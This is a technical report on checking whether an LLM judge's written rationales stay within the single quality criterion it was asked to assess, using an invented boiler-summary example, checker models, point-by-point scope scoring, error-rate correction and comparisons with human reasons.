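# Checking whether an LLM judge's written reasons stay on the criterion it was given

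## What it means for a judge's reasons to stay on one criterion

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text written by another model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three main uses: measuring system performance, improving models by supplying a training signal or feedback, and labelling or generating data. A judge can give one overall mark, but developers often ask it about a single named quality, called the aspect or criterion, such as fluency or factual consistency. The judge returns a verdict (a score, a label or a preference between two texts) and usually a rationale, which is free text giving its reasons. The prompt may ask for the rationale before or after the verdict.

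A judge told to assess fluency may also comment on missing facts in its rationale, and then it is unclear what its fluency score measures. Testing for this is part of meta-evaluation, the evaluation of the judge itself. Most meta-evaluation work examines scores, and only a few studies examine which qualities the rationales cover.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Themis*, a paper on a model they trained as a judge, write the process as a function:

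*s*, [*a*] = *E*(*t*, *i*, [*r*], [*c*])

Here *t* is the text under evaluation, and *i* is the input from which a system produced it (for a summary, the source document). *r* stands for reference texts, such as a summary written by a person, and *c* for the criteria, meaning the aspect's name and sometimes its definition. *E* is the evaluator, *s* is the rating, and *a* is any additional information, chiefly the written analysis. Square brackets mark optional terms. An evaluation without *r* is reference-free, and one without *c* is general. This report is about evaluations that include both *c* and *a*, and how to check whether *a* stays within *c*.

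Consider an invented case. The board of a housing co-operative meets and decides to replace its boiler. The minutes put the next meeting on 14 May. A system summarises them:

> The board met on Tuesday to discuss the heating. Several members complained about the boiler, which is old. The next meeting is on 4 May.

A developer asks a judge to rate only the fluency of this summary, from 1 to 5. The prompt defines fluency as the "quality of individual sentences, are they well-written and grammatically correct", which is the definition that human annotators received for SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries. The judge gives the summary a 3 and writes that the sentences read smoothly, the phrase about the boiler's age is clumsy, the date contradicts the source, and the main decision is missing.

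### Which points are out of scope

An out-of-scope point is a statement in a rationale that assesses a quality outside the assigned aspect's definition. By the SummEval definition, the remarks on the smooth sentences and the clumsy phrase are in scope, and the remarks on the date and the missing decision are out of scope. Aspect alignment is the degree to which a rationale's evaluative points fall within the assigned aspect. Here two of the four points do, but a plain count gives a passing remark the same weight as a decisive objection.

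Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, noticed that GPT-3.5's analyses of fluency included assessments of other aspects. GPT-3.5 is an old model. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports that two newer judges' scores separate four summary criteria about as much as experts' scores do, though the judges group the criteria differently. That result covers only scores, so it doesn't show whether the newer judges' written reasons stay on one criterion.

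*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) draws on three surveys of published evaluations and sorts 111 criteria, first by what an evaluator has to look at. Some criteria, including fluency, need only the output. Others also need the input, a set of target outputs, or something outside the system, such as a user with a task to finish. An evaluator couldn't spot the wrong date or the missing decision without reading the minutes, and QCET puts these errors under consistency with the input and absence of omissions. One can therefore test each point in a fluency rationale by asking whether a reader who had never seen the source could have made it. This test catches only some of the points that stray from fluency. A complaint that the sentences come in an odd order passes, because a reader can see the problem from the summary alone,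 but the SummEval definition confines fluency to individual sentences.

### Hard cases

Some criteria contain others. Hu, Gao and colleagues read about 300 papers and arranged eleven common criteria in a tree, with grammaticality under fluency and fluency under readability. A judge scoring fluency can cite a tense error and stay on its criterion, because their definition of fluency includes correct grammar, but a judge scoring grammaticality strays if it criticizes "of an age that is old", which is awkward but breaks no rule.

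In QCET, Belz and colleagues instead put grammaticality and fluency on separate branches. Grammaticality covers countable errors of form. Fluency covers how well the text flows, and even a text with no disfluencies might still flow better. Under this scheme, a judge that lists a tense error under fluency has arguably strayed from the criterion, unless it adds that the error disrupts reading. It would be hard to show that either scheme is the correct one. A rule that Belz and colleagues use to classify published evaluations is more useful. If the criterion's name, its definition and the question put to evaluators disagree, they go by the question. For a judge, that means going by the words of the prompt. The SummEval wording mentions grammar, so grammatical errors count under fluency there.

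Aspects can also overlap without either containing the other. Hu, Gao and colleagues count repetition against fluency, while QCET treats nonredundancy as a separate criterion. If a developer's list has both, a remark that the summary makes the same point twice is in scope under both, and a scope check will pass it both times. The fault is then counted twice because of the list, even though the judge made no error. To find such pairs, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which compares sets of grading criteria, treats a general criterion as covering a specific one if the same or a very similar event would affect both in ordinary scoring, even if they differ in wording or level of detail. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), on the evaluation of Russian-language models, merged two criteria when at least three annotators thought they correlated, which happened for 13.8% of pairs, and ended with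 thirteen criteria.

A single error can also hurt a text in two ways. Suppose the summary had read "The board decided replace not the boiler." A reader stumbles over the sentence and also cannot tell what the board decided. Error annotators settle such cases with fixed rules. Under the translation-error scheme in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), an annotator who finds several errors in one stretch of text marks only the most severe. If they are equally severe, the annotator chooses the first matching category on a fixed list, which puts accuracy ahead of fluency. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) counts a wrong day of the week as a name error rather than a word error, and overrides annotators who marked it otherwise.

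Decrees of this kind suit annotators who must put every fault in exactly one box. A judge with one aspect to assess has no boxes to choose from, and for its rationale the better unit is the effect it describes. If the judge writes that the word order makes the reader stumble, the point belongs to fluency. If it writes that the reader cannot learn what the board decided, the same fault has turned into a complaint about content. (Hu, Gao and colleagues' definition of fluency asks for "clear meanings", and under that definition both remarks would be in.)

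"This summary of a board meeting reads smoothly" names the topic but assesses nothing about it, so it contains no out-of-scope point. "The date is wrong, but that does not affect fluency" does assess accuracy, so it is out of scope by the definition, even with the disclaimer. It helps to record such points separately from complaints with no disclaimer. The disclaimer may also be untrue. Criterion leakage occurs when a quality belonging to one aspect changes the verdict on another, and it is a property of the score. A judge can state that the wrong date does not affect fluency and still lower the fluency score because of it, or mention the date and give the same score it would have given anyway.

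The hardest case is a vague or missing definition, which is common. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people rated the output of text-generating systems. They counted 478 uses of a quality criterion under 204 different names, covering 71 distinct criteria. The paper gave no definition in 279 of the 478 cases. "Fluency" alone stood for fifteen different criteria or mixtures of criteria. One definition that Belz and colleagues quote asks whether the text "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic". If the judge's prompt used that definition, a remark about faulty logic would be in scope for fluency.

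The same problem occurs in work with LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how three papers had instructed judges to rate fluency on SummEval. Only one used the benchmark's definition. Another used a new definition covering spelling, punctuation and word choice. The third gave no definition and asked which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage". That phrase encourages a comparison with the source, so it could partly explain why a judge asked about fluency would remark on a wrong date.

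Hu, Gao and colleagues separate two problems. A definition may be clear but differ from other people's, or it may be too vague for anyone to be sure what it means. A scope check still works with a clear but unusual definition, provided that the checker reads the definition and does not rely on the criterion's name. With a vague definition, many points have no right answer, and the checker should mark them "undetermined". The remedy is mostly to write definitions down. Under the documentation guidelines in *LLJ Cards* (2026), people who use judges should record the concept they want to measure, the criteria and the definitions. Hu, Lin and colleagues collected 58 rated datasets to train their judge, found that many named aspects without defining them, and wrote the missing definitions by hand.

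People make the same mistakes. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners of natural language generation and surveyed 61. One told them that linguists regard fluency and grammaticality as clearly distinct but that most people in the field do not know the distinction. Another said that the overlap between criteria becomes noticeable when one tries to rate texts by hand. The questions given to raters can add to the confusion. Howcroft and colleagues found fifty that combined two or more criteria. They also had trouble deciding which criterion each paper had really evaluated. In a trial on ten papers, agreement between nine annotators on this was only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the papers left out information. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed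 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that details of the rating procedure are still frequently missing.

Hu, Gao and colleagues asked 40 annotators which aspects a planted fault should affect. When the annotators had detailed definitions, their answers matched the team's tree 94.4% of the time, the best rate of any style of definition tested. People therefore disagree about scope partly because of poor instructions, and a human verdict on whether a judge has strayed from its criterion is about as reliable as the definition the person was given.

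### In scope, true, supportive, faithful

Scope is one of four properties that one might want from a rationale, and they are easy to confuse. The notation helps distinguish them because each involves comparing the rationale *a* with something different.

A rationale is in scope if its points fall within the criterion *c*. It is true if its claims about the text *t* are correct, checked against the input *i* where necessary. It supports the verdict if a reader who accepted its points would expect a score of about *s*. It is faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that determined the score, which depends on how the evaluator *E* arrived at its output. For the boiler summary and its fluency score of 3, the table gives four invented rationales, each with one of these properties and without the other three. The second column stipulates what determined the score, which a reader could not know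 from the rationale.

| Stated reason | What really set the score | In scope | True | Supports a 3 | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every phrase is natural. | The missing decision | Yes | No | No | No |
| The summary keeps to the topic of heating. | The clumsy phrase | No | Yes | No | No |
| The summary names the wrong board members. | The clumsy phrase | No | No | Yes | No |
| The date of the next meeting is right. | The belief that the date is right, which raised the score from 2 to 3 | No | No | No | Yes |

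The judge's original four points do better. All four are true, and one compliment with three complaints of varying weight fits a 3 well enough. Two of them are in scope. We don't know whether they faithfully reflect how the judge reached the score. If the judge took marks off only for the clumsy phrase, the remarks about the date and the decision are clutter around a sound fluency score. If it took a mark off for the missing decision, the rationale accurately reports criterion leakage, which is useful to a developer. Deleting the two stray remarks would then make the rationale perfectly aligned but leave the contaminated score unchanged.

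The four properties also need different tests. When preparing training data, Hu, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 re-read candidate evaluations and check separately whether the analysis agreed with the rating (support) and whether it agreed with the aspect (scope). Checking truth means going back to the text and its source. Faithfulness cannot be established by reading and needs an experiment on the judge. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with LLM judges, requires a written reason for every verdict but warns that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

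### Why it matters where a fault is counted

Suppose the developer rates summaries on fluency, coherence, consistency with the source and relevance, and takes the mean. A judge that counts each fault once gives the boiler summary 4, 5, 3 and 2, a mean of 3.5. A second judge that also takes a mark off fluency and coherence for the missing decision gives it 3, 4, 3 and 2, a mean of 3.0. A rival summary with marks of 2, 4, 4 and 3 averages 3.25, so it ranks below the boiler summary under the first judge and above it under the second, even though both judges identify the same faults.

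Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this kind of error to a physician who treats two blood markers of the same inflammation as independent evidence. They also give it a mathematical form. Let each criterion cast a vote on which of two answers is better, with weights *w*. Let *μ* record how far each criterion's votes lean towards the truly better answer, and let Σ be the covariance of the votes' errors. Then, under fairly mild assumptions,

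P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−½ · (*w*ᵀ*μ*)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*))

Correlated errors increase the denominator and weaken the guarantee. With *m* criteria of equal weight and quality, whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, the fraction is *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) times what a single criterion would give. For five criteria, that is five times if the errors are independent, but only about 1.5 times if their correlation is 0.6. Leakage raises *ρ* because a judge that lets one fault affect its judgement of every criterion repeats the same mistake on each.

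Shen and colleagues tested LLM judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs. With the same kind of criteria, a GPT-4o judge was 70.0% accurate using equal weights and 73.3% accurate using weights that correct for correlation. A Llama 3.1 judge's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.8%. These are modest gains in verdict accuracy, and they did not examine whether the judges' rationales kept to their criteria.

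Correlated scores do not prove that a judge is letting one criterion influence its score on another, because competent work tends to be good in several ways at once. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five criteria that were meant to be distinct, over 210 attempts. It concludes that they probably measure two or three underlying things, but it also finds that each of the five still contributed something to the decision to accept or reject. Chehbouni and colleagues place the concern about influence between criteria under discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one quality should not pick up another.

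A missing decision may be the worst fault a summary can have, but that is a poor reason for a judge to count it three times, because a developer who thinks relevance matters most can openly give it more weight. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) makes a related argument about lists of criteria drawn up by several simulated roles. It removes exact duplicates, which would distort the result, but keeps criteria that are merely similar because agreement between roles may signal importance. That is a fair reason to keep two similar criteria on a list, but it doesn't justify letting a judge consider relevance when scoring fluency.

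Developers score aspects separately so that they know what to fix. A team that sees a run of 3s for fluency will work on the prose, perhaps by training the system on better-written summaries. If the missing decision was what lowered the scores, the team will be working on sentences that were mostly fine. In the boiler case, the team could have learned this by reading the rationales, since the judge explicitly wrote that the decision was missing, but a team with thousands of summaries is more likely to look at the averages.

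## Using a second model to check the rationale against the criterion

A language model can check thousands of rationales when a team cannot read them all. The checker, either a second model or the judge's own model in a fresh call, receives the aspect's definition and the rationale and decides whether the rationale's points fall within the definition. This provides evidence about the rationales rather than the scores, although several of the studies below measure a checker's benefit only by its effect on the scores.

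### The inspection step in Themis

The most direct published check is a step in preparing the training data for Themis, a 2024 judge model. Hu, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 evaluate each of about half a million texts ten times, writing an analysis before each rating. They instructed it to keep to "the strict boundaries of the evaluation criterion" and threatened a penalty for straying. Because models in earlier work had confused criteria anyway, the team also had GPT-4 inspect the finished evaluations.

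The inspection used two separate prompts. The first, Aspect Alignment, frames the task as marking a piece of writing. GPT-4 receives an "aspect description" and a "review", which is the analysis, renamed so that GPT-4 would not get confused about which evaluation to do. GPT-4 writes a short analysis of whether the review rests solely on the aspect description, "without mentioning any other points out of scope", and then gives a rating from 1 to 5. For the second prompt, Polarity Consistency, the original rating is converted into one of five phrases running from "negative" to "positive", and GPT-4 judges whether the review's attitude matches. This tests whether the analysis supports the rating, rather than whether it stays on the criterion.

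The alignment prompt leaves out the text under evaluation, its source and the rating. This is sensible because scope is a relation between the rationale and the criterion, so a checker can assess the boiler rationale without the boiler summary. A checker that never sees the minutes also can't start evaluating the summary itself. The drawback is that a rationale can be ambiguous without the text. For example, "The second sentence is confusing" could be a complaint about wording or about content.

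The prompt also doesn't describe what each rating means. For the boiler rationale, a checker could justify a 1, because the question requires strict alignment, or a 3, because half the points comply. Hu, Lin and colleagues prioritised evaluations that did well on both prompts but don't state a cutoff. They also favoured texts on which GPT-4's ten ratings agreed with each other and with human ratings. The whole process produced about 67,000 training samples.

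It is hard to tell how much the scope check contributed, because no ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes) isolates it. The finished Themis had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.542 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.476 when the team trained the model on 67,000 unselected samples and 0.493 when they trained it on all of the unselected data. Selection therefore seems to have helped, but the selected data differed from the raw data in the balance of tasks and ratings, the stability of GPT-4's ratings, their agreement with people, and having gone through both inspections.

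These figures also concern scores, so even a clean ablation would have shown how the check affects Themis's ratings, not whether Themis's own rationales stay on their aspect. The team doesn't report how many analyses GPT-4 marked down for straying, or whether people would have agreed with it. In perturbation tests, Themis still lowered its ratings on aspects that a planted fault should not have affected, though by less than GPT-4 did.

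### Checkers that ask a wider question

Later checkers mostly ask whether a rationale is good, and a rationale can be good in their sense while wandering well outside its criterion.

A checker that rewards thoroughness may even favour rationales that stray from their criterion. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, had models score judgments from 1 to 5 on seven weighted criteria and kept the judgments whose weighted mean exceeded 4.5. Completeness of the evaluation has a weight of 0.15, and none of the seven criteria is scope. Suppose a fluency rationale gets 3 for completeness because it discusses only the sentences, but would get 5 if it also mentioned the wrong date and the missing decision. Those two remarks would add 0.3 to the mean, so a rationale at 4.4 would rise to 4.7 and pass because it strayed. Another criterion, "relevance to context", could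 lower its score if the checking model counted the assigned criterion as part of the context, but the name does not require that.

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking whether reasons stay on the criterion, because every text it checks is supposed to be about a single trait. In its essay-marking system, one GPT-4o-mini agent argues for an essay's strengths on one trait from the marking scheme, and another argues for its weaknesses on that trait. GPT-5-mini then reads each argument, along with the trait, the essay and the agent's instructions. It gives each argument separate marks from 1 to 3 for following instructions, justifying claims and citing evidence from the essay. A hallucinated quotation or another severe failure reduces the total to zero.

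The team refined the prompts partly to stop agents from mixing several traits in one argument, so an argument that covers other traits ought to lose marks for following instructions. But an agent also loses those marks if it proposes a score, or if it discusses the placeholders that hide names in the essays, which was the most common failure of the agent looking for weaknesses. We therefore can't tell from a low mark whether the agent left its trait. High marks are not very informative either. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum for following instructions in 76.5% of cases and for evidence in 93.1%, and the team did not compare its marks with human ones. An argument about vocabulary with two exact quotations could still get full marks for evidence even if the assigned trait were organisation.

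A checker can also look for one particular point that the rationale ought to contain. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers in which one answer has a single planted error, such as a fabricated fact or a missing condition. They asked seven judges which answer was better and why. When a judge chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which knew the type of error, checked whether the rationale had identified it. Generic praise for the better answer fails, and so does a rationale that identifies only some other error. But a rationale that names the planted error and then complains about the tone passes, because the test checks only whether the rationale identifies the planted error. The judges were also not given a single criterion. Their prompt asked which answer was better overall, and the team deliberately kept it vague to avoid imposing its own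 view of what judges should weigh.

Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, include the criterion in their check. They train a small model to write a short explanation under each of several criteria (accuracy, coherence and coverage for summaries) and have a larger one, Qwen-3-VL-32B, accept or reject each explanation. An acceptable explanation must identify relevant evidence, be too specific to serve for a different task, and connect the evidence to "the relevant criterion or task objective". Because of the "or", an explanation could pass by connecting its evidence to the task alone. For example, a remark about a missing decision, placed under coherence, is specific and relevant to rating a summary, but it has nothing to do with coherence.

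Some checkers compare the rationale with something other than the criterion. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an auditor model checks whether a critique supports its verdict. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a meta-judge compares the judge's reason for failing a text with a human's reason.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) suggests that a capable model may not notice straying from the criterion unless it is asked a specific question about it. The paper studies explanations that language models give for denying a request. Three LLM judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct, and they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or a 5. Those ratings hardly separated the explanations whose advice would have got the request allowed from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is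 perfect separation. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, one judge reached 0.96 on the same kind of text.

The same experiment gives a reason to ask about scope in a separate call. The judge's ratings of general quality separated good advice from bad at 0.94 when that question followed the one about outcomes, but at only 0.89 when it was asked alone, so part of the judge's apparent skill came from the question about outcomes. A checker that assesses truth, support and scope in one prompt may also let its answer to one question influence the others, which is the fault it is supposed to find in the judge.

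### Checking point by point

None of these checkers counts the points in a rationale. The procedure proposed below does, but no study cited here has scored scope this way.

1. Give the checker the aspect's name and definition exactly as the judge received them, the developer's other aspects with their definitions, and the rationale without its score.
2. Have the checker split the rationale into points, each making one assessment.
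3. Have it label each point as in scope, out of scope, shared (the assigned definition covers it, but so does another on the list), non-evaluative or undetermined. For every point it calls in scope or shared, it must quote the words of the definition that cover it.
4. Add the in-scope and shared points, and divide by the total of in-scope, shared and out-of-scope points. Leave non-evaluative and undetermined points out of the calculation, but report how many there were.

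Some evidence suggests that models can split written reasons into single points. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this with people's free-text reasons for preferring an answer. The researchers checked 93 random cases by hand and found that the points faithfully reflected the originals.

For the boiler rationale, the in-scope share is 2 of 4, or 0.5. The labels also show which aspects the out-of-scope points belong to, in this case consistency and relevance. Over a thousand rationales, a developer could see which other aspect appears most often when the judge is supposed to assess only fluency.

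Adding a non-evaluative remark would not change the share. Adding a shared point, such as a complaint about repetition when two criteria on the list cover repetition, would raise it to 3 of 5.

The share of in-scope points depends on how finely the checker splits the rationale. If the judge had called the sentences "grammatical, natural and well punctuated", the checker could count one point or three, and the share would be 0.5 or 0.67. A judge can also raise its share by padding the rationale with compliments on the prose, so it helps to report the number of out-of-scope points as well. Averaging the shares across rationales can give a different result from pooling the points. If one rationale has 2 of 4 points in scope and another has 1 of 1, the mean share is 0.75, but the pooled share is 3 of 5, or 0.6.

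It takes less work to ask only whether the rationale contains any point outside the definition. The answer is yes for the boiler rationale, but it is also yes for a rationale with nine points about fluency and one about the date, so longer rationales are more likely to be flagged. If each point has a 10% chance of straying, independently of the others, then 34% of four-point rationales and 57% of eight-point rationales contain a stray point. Two judges that stray at the same rate per point would therefore appear to differ if one of them writes more. The checker's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly objects to 5% of in-scope points, it will flag about a third of eight-point rationales that have no stray points.

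Li, Mohamud and colleagues compared the two formats on a different task, picking out correct judgments. Of the original GPT-4o-mini judgments, 61.7% were right. Among those that passed a true-or-false check, 61.6% to 63.4% were right, depending on the checking model, so the check made little difference. Among those selected by their scores on the seven criteria, 63.8% to 70.2% were right. Some of that advantage may come from the strict cutoff of 4.5, which lets fewer judgments through, rather than from the more detailed questions.

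A yes-or-no check may be good enough for discarding doubtful training examples, as in Themis, because a team with half a million samples can spare some sound ones. An audit that compares judges needs the counts.

### Testing the checker

A checker is itself a judge whose only criterion is scope, so it needs its own meta-evaluation. The basic method is to have people label a sample of rationales using the same definitions, without seeing the checker's answers.

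Li, Liu and colleagues' validation of their checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a useful example, including its weaknesses, although the checker looked for planted errors and not for scope. One annotator reviewed 120 rationales and agreed with the checker on 110. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.83 out of 1. In all ten disagreements, the checker rejected a rationale that the annotator accepted, and six involved missing conditions. The annotator could see the checker's answers, which the team acknowledges probably inflated the agreement.

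The team's sample also included too few accepted rationales to estimate precisely how often the checker misses a bad one. The checker had rejected 78 of 700 rationales. The annotator reviewed all 78 and upheld 68 of the rejections, then reviewed 42 of the 622 accepted rationales and found nothing wrong with them. If the 42 were a random draw, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 7% of the accepted rationales being bad. That would be about 43 of the 622, and the checker would have caught only 68 of 111 bad rationales, or 61%. An audit of scope will have the same problem whenever the checker flags few rationales, and labeling more of the unflagged ones is the remedy.

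Planting known faults requires less labelling. One can take a rationale that people consider clean, insert an out-of-scope sentence such as "The date of the next meeting is wrong", and see whether the checker flags it. This test is a proposal, but Ghari and colleagues tested a different fault by replacing the text under one or two criteria in each explanation with generic filler. Acceptance fell from 98.2% to 68.0% for explanations about summaries, from 84.6% to 33.8% for those about the safety of an AI assistant, and from 99.9% to 84.6% for those about book recommendations.

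Their checker clearly detected the filler, yet in two of the three tasks it still accepted most of the damaged explanations. Some of those acceptances may be right, because the untouched parts could still be useful. The team notes that it had no human labels for usefulness, so the number of correct acceptances is unknown. Inserting an out-of-scope sentence would give a result that is easier to interpret, since one such sentence is enough to make "yes" the correct answer to the yes-or-no question. Inserting an in-scope sentence, such as "The last sentence is abrupt", into other rationales would help show whether the checker is simply reacting to added text.

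Planted sentences tend to be too blatant. A real judge is more likely to write that the summary is "hard to follow because it never says what the board decided", which is a complaint about content worded as a complaint about fluency.

Another test keeps the rationale but gives the checker the wrong aspect. If the checker is told that the boiler rationale was about relevance, meaning how well the summary captures the key points, only the remark about the missing decision is in scope, so the in-scope share should fall from 2 of 4 to 1 of 4. If it stays at 2 of 4, the checker is not using the definition. A variant keeps the word "fluency" but changes its definition to include correct logic. A remark about faulty logic should then change from out of scope to in scope. If it doesn't, the checker is relying on the word instead of the definition.

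Both versions are proposals, and the checker may not pay enough attention to the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria while keeping the conversation and the response fixed. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from LLaMA. These figures are for verdicts, though, and a checker that only has to compare a short rationale with a definition may pay more attention to the definition.

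One can also hide the aspect's name and have the checker pick from a list the aspect the rationale is about. This too is a proposal for judges' rationales, though *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) did something similar with product recommendations. GPT-5.2 sorted explanations by how they presented a product's sustainability, without being told how each was meant to present it. The researchers also included control explanations that didn't mention sustainability, and GPT-5.2 correctly found no mention of it in them.

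Having a second model guess the criterion from the rationale checks the rationale's main theme but can miss individual points that stray from the criterion. Two of the boiler rationale's four points concern fluency and no other aspect has more than one, so the second model would likely guess "fluency" and the rationale would pass. The test is better at catching a judge that writes the same general review whatever criterion it is given. With four aspects on the list, the second model would guess correctly for such a judge about a quarter of the time. The evaluator has to remove the aspect's name and close synonyms from the rationale first, because an opening like "In terms of fluency" gives the answer away.

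### Correcting for the checker's errors

Once people have labelled a sample, the checker's error rates can correct its overall count. Sensitivity is the proportion of straying rationales that the checker flags. Specificity is the proportion of clean rationales that it passes. The flagged rationales are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

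Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges' verdicts, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator. It works equally well for a checker's flags.

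Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and flags 20% of rationales. The true share of rationales that stray from the criterion is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 rationales, about 143 stray, and the checker catches 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 clean ones, so only 114 of its 200 flags (57%) are correct.

The correction fixes the count but leaves the individual flags unchanged. A team that deletes every flagged rationale will discard 86 sound ones and keep 29 that stray from the criterion, so it would do better to have someone read the 200.

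With these error rates, the uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than a third of rationales stray from the criterion, because false alarms then outnumber misses. It is too low when more than a third stray. If the checker flags 10% of rationales or fewer, the corrected estimate is zero, because false alarms alone could account for that many flags.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. If the example used 1,000 checked rationales and 200 labelled ones, half of which stray from the criterion, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 22%, which is wide for an audit. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most rationales are clean and even a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them.

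Their remedy is to label a small pilot sample, for example ten rationales of each kind, then use the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. In this example, the best split is about 164 clean rationales and 36 straying ones, which narrows the interval to about 7% to 22%. The labelled sample doesn't need to match the full set's mix of clean and straying rationales, because the formula uses only the two error rates.

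Those error rates have to apply to the rationales under audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models. For example, a checker might flag 20% of the rationales from each of two judges when the auditor has measured its error rates only on the first. With those error rates applied to both, each judge appears to stray from the criterion 14% of the time. But if the second judge writes longer rationales, on which the checker's specificity is only 0.82, that judge's true rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3%. Errors in the corrected rate grow as sensitivity + specificity − 1 shrinks, because the correction divides by that quantity. Dividing by 0.70 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 1.4. For a checker with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70, the factor is 3.3.

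### When the checker shares the judge's confusion

Hu, Lin and colleagues added their inspection step because models such as GPT-4 confuse criteria, but they also used GPT-4 for the inspection. A model that lowers a text's fluency score because facts are missing might also accept a rationale that treats missing facts as a fluency problem. Chehbouni and colleagues note that language models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, so using a different model might not prevent this confusion.

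How serious this is depends on why the judge strayed. A judge that reads the minutes alongside the summary may mention the missing decision simply because it is the most conspicuous fault. A checker that sees only a definition and four remarks doesn't see the minutes, so even the same model could label the remark correctly. If the judge strayed because it treats completeness as part of fluency, a second call to the same model will probably do the same. The written definition is then the only thing in the prompt that could correct it, which is a good reason to make the checker quote the words of the definition that cover each point.

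Using a checker from another model family reduces its overlap with the model that wrote the rationales. Ghari and colleagues chose Qwen so that the checker would differ from the model that had supplied their training explanations. Li, Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of their seven judges, but two of the judges were also Claude models, so they looked for favouritism. On 26 rationales by the Claude judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest checker, accepting 50%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and 73% for the human annotator.

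That is some evidence against leniency towards related models, but it shows little about whether models share the same idea of a criterion. The checkers already knew what type of error to look for, so a mistaken idea of the criterion would have had little effect on their answers. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same writing, in which "fluency" has no settled meaning. If two checkers agree that a remark belongs to fluency, they may both have picked up the same loose usage.

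An auditor can measure shared confusion with human labels, because it lowers the checker's sensitivity to the judge's own stray points. A test on planted sentences could miss it. Suppose the checker catches 80% of planted sentences but only 50% of the rationales in which the judge really strayed. If its specificity is 0.90 and it flags 20% of rationales, the true rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or 25%, rather than the 14% calculated from the planted sentences. An auditor with a small budget for human labels should therefore use most of them on the judge's real rationales, particularly those the checker passed, since any confusion the two models share will be there.

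## Comparing the judge's reasons with human reasons

A checker can share the judge's mistaken idea of a criterion, so an audit needs people at some point. They can grade the judge's rationale, or they can write their own reasons about the same text, which are then compared with the judge's, usually by a model. Both designs give evidence about rationales rather than scores. But the studies below test whether the judge's reasons are correct or resemble human ones, and a reason can be both correct and similar to a human one while belonging to another criterion.

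### People grade the rationale

*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) describes a judge that assesses one aspect of a text at a time. Five open-weight models each mark spans of text as faulty, explain each fault and rate its severity. A sixth model merges their lists of faults. The team also trained a small Llama model to imitate this ensemble.

Five expert annotators graded the ensemble, the small model and TIGERScore, an earlier judge that also marks spans. Each system had evaluated the same 40 basketball game descriptions, generated from statistics, for a total of 120 outputs. The annotators recorded whether each span contained an error, contained no error, was hallucinated or was missing. They marked each explanation as correct, partially correct, incomplete, vague, incorrect or not describing an error.

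The ensemble reported 366 faults. The span contained a real error in 83% of them, and the explanation was correct in 63%. The small model reported 308 faults, with real errors in 72% of the spans and correct explanations for 39% of the faults. TIGERScore reported 65 faults, with real errors in 32% of the spans and correct explanations for 38% of the faults.

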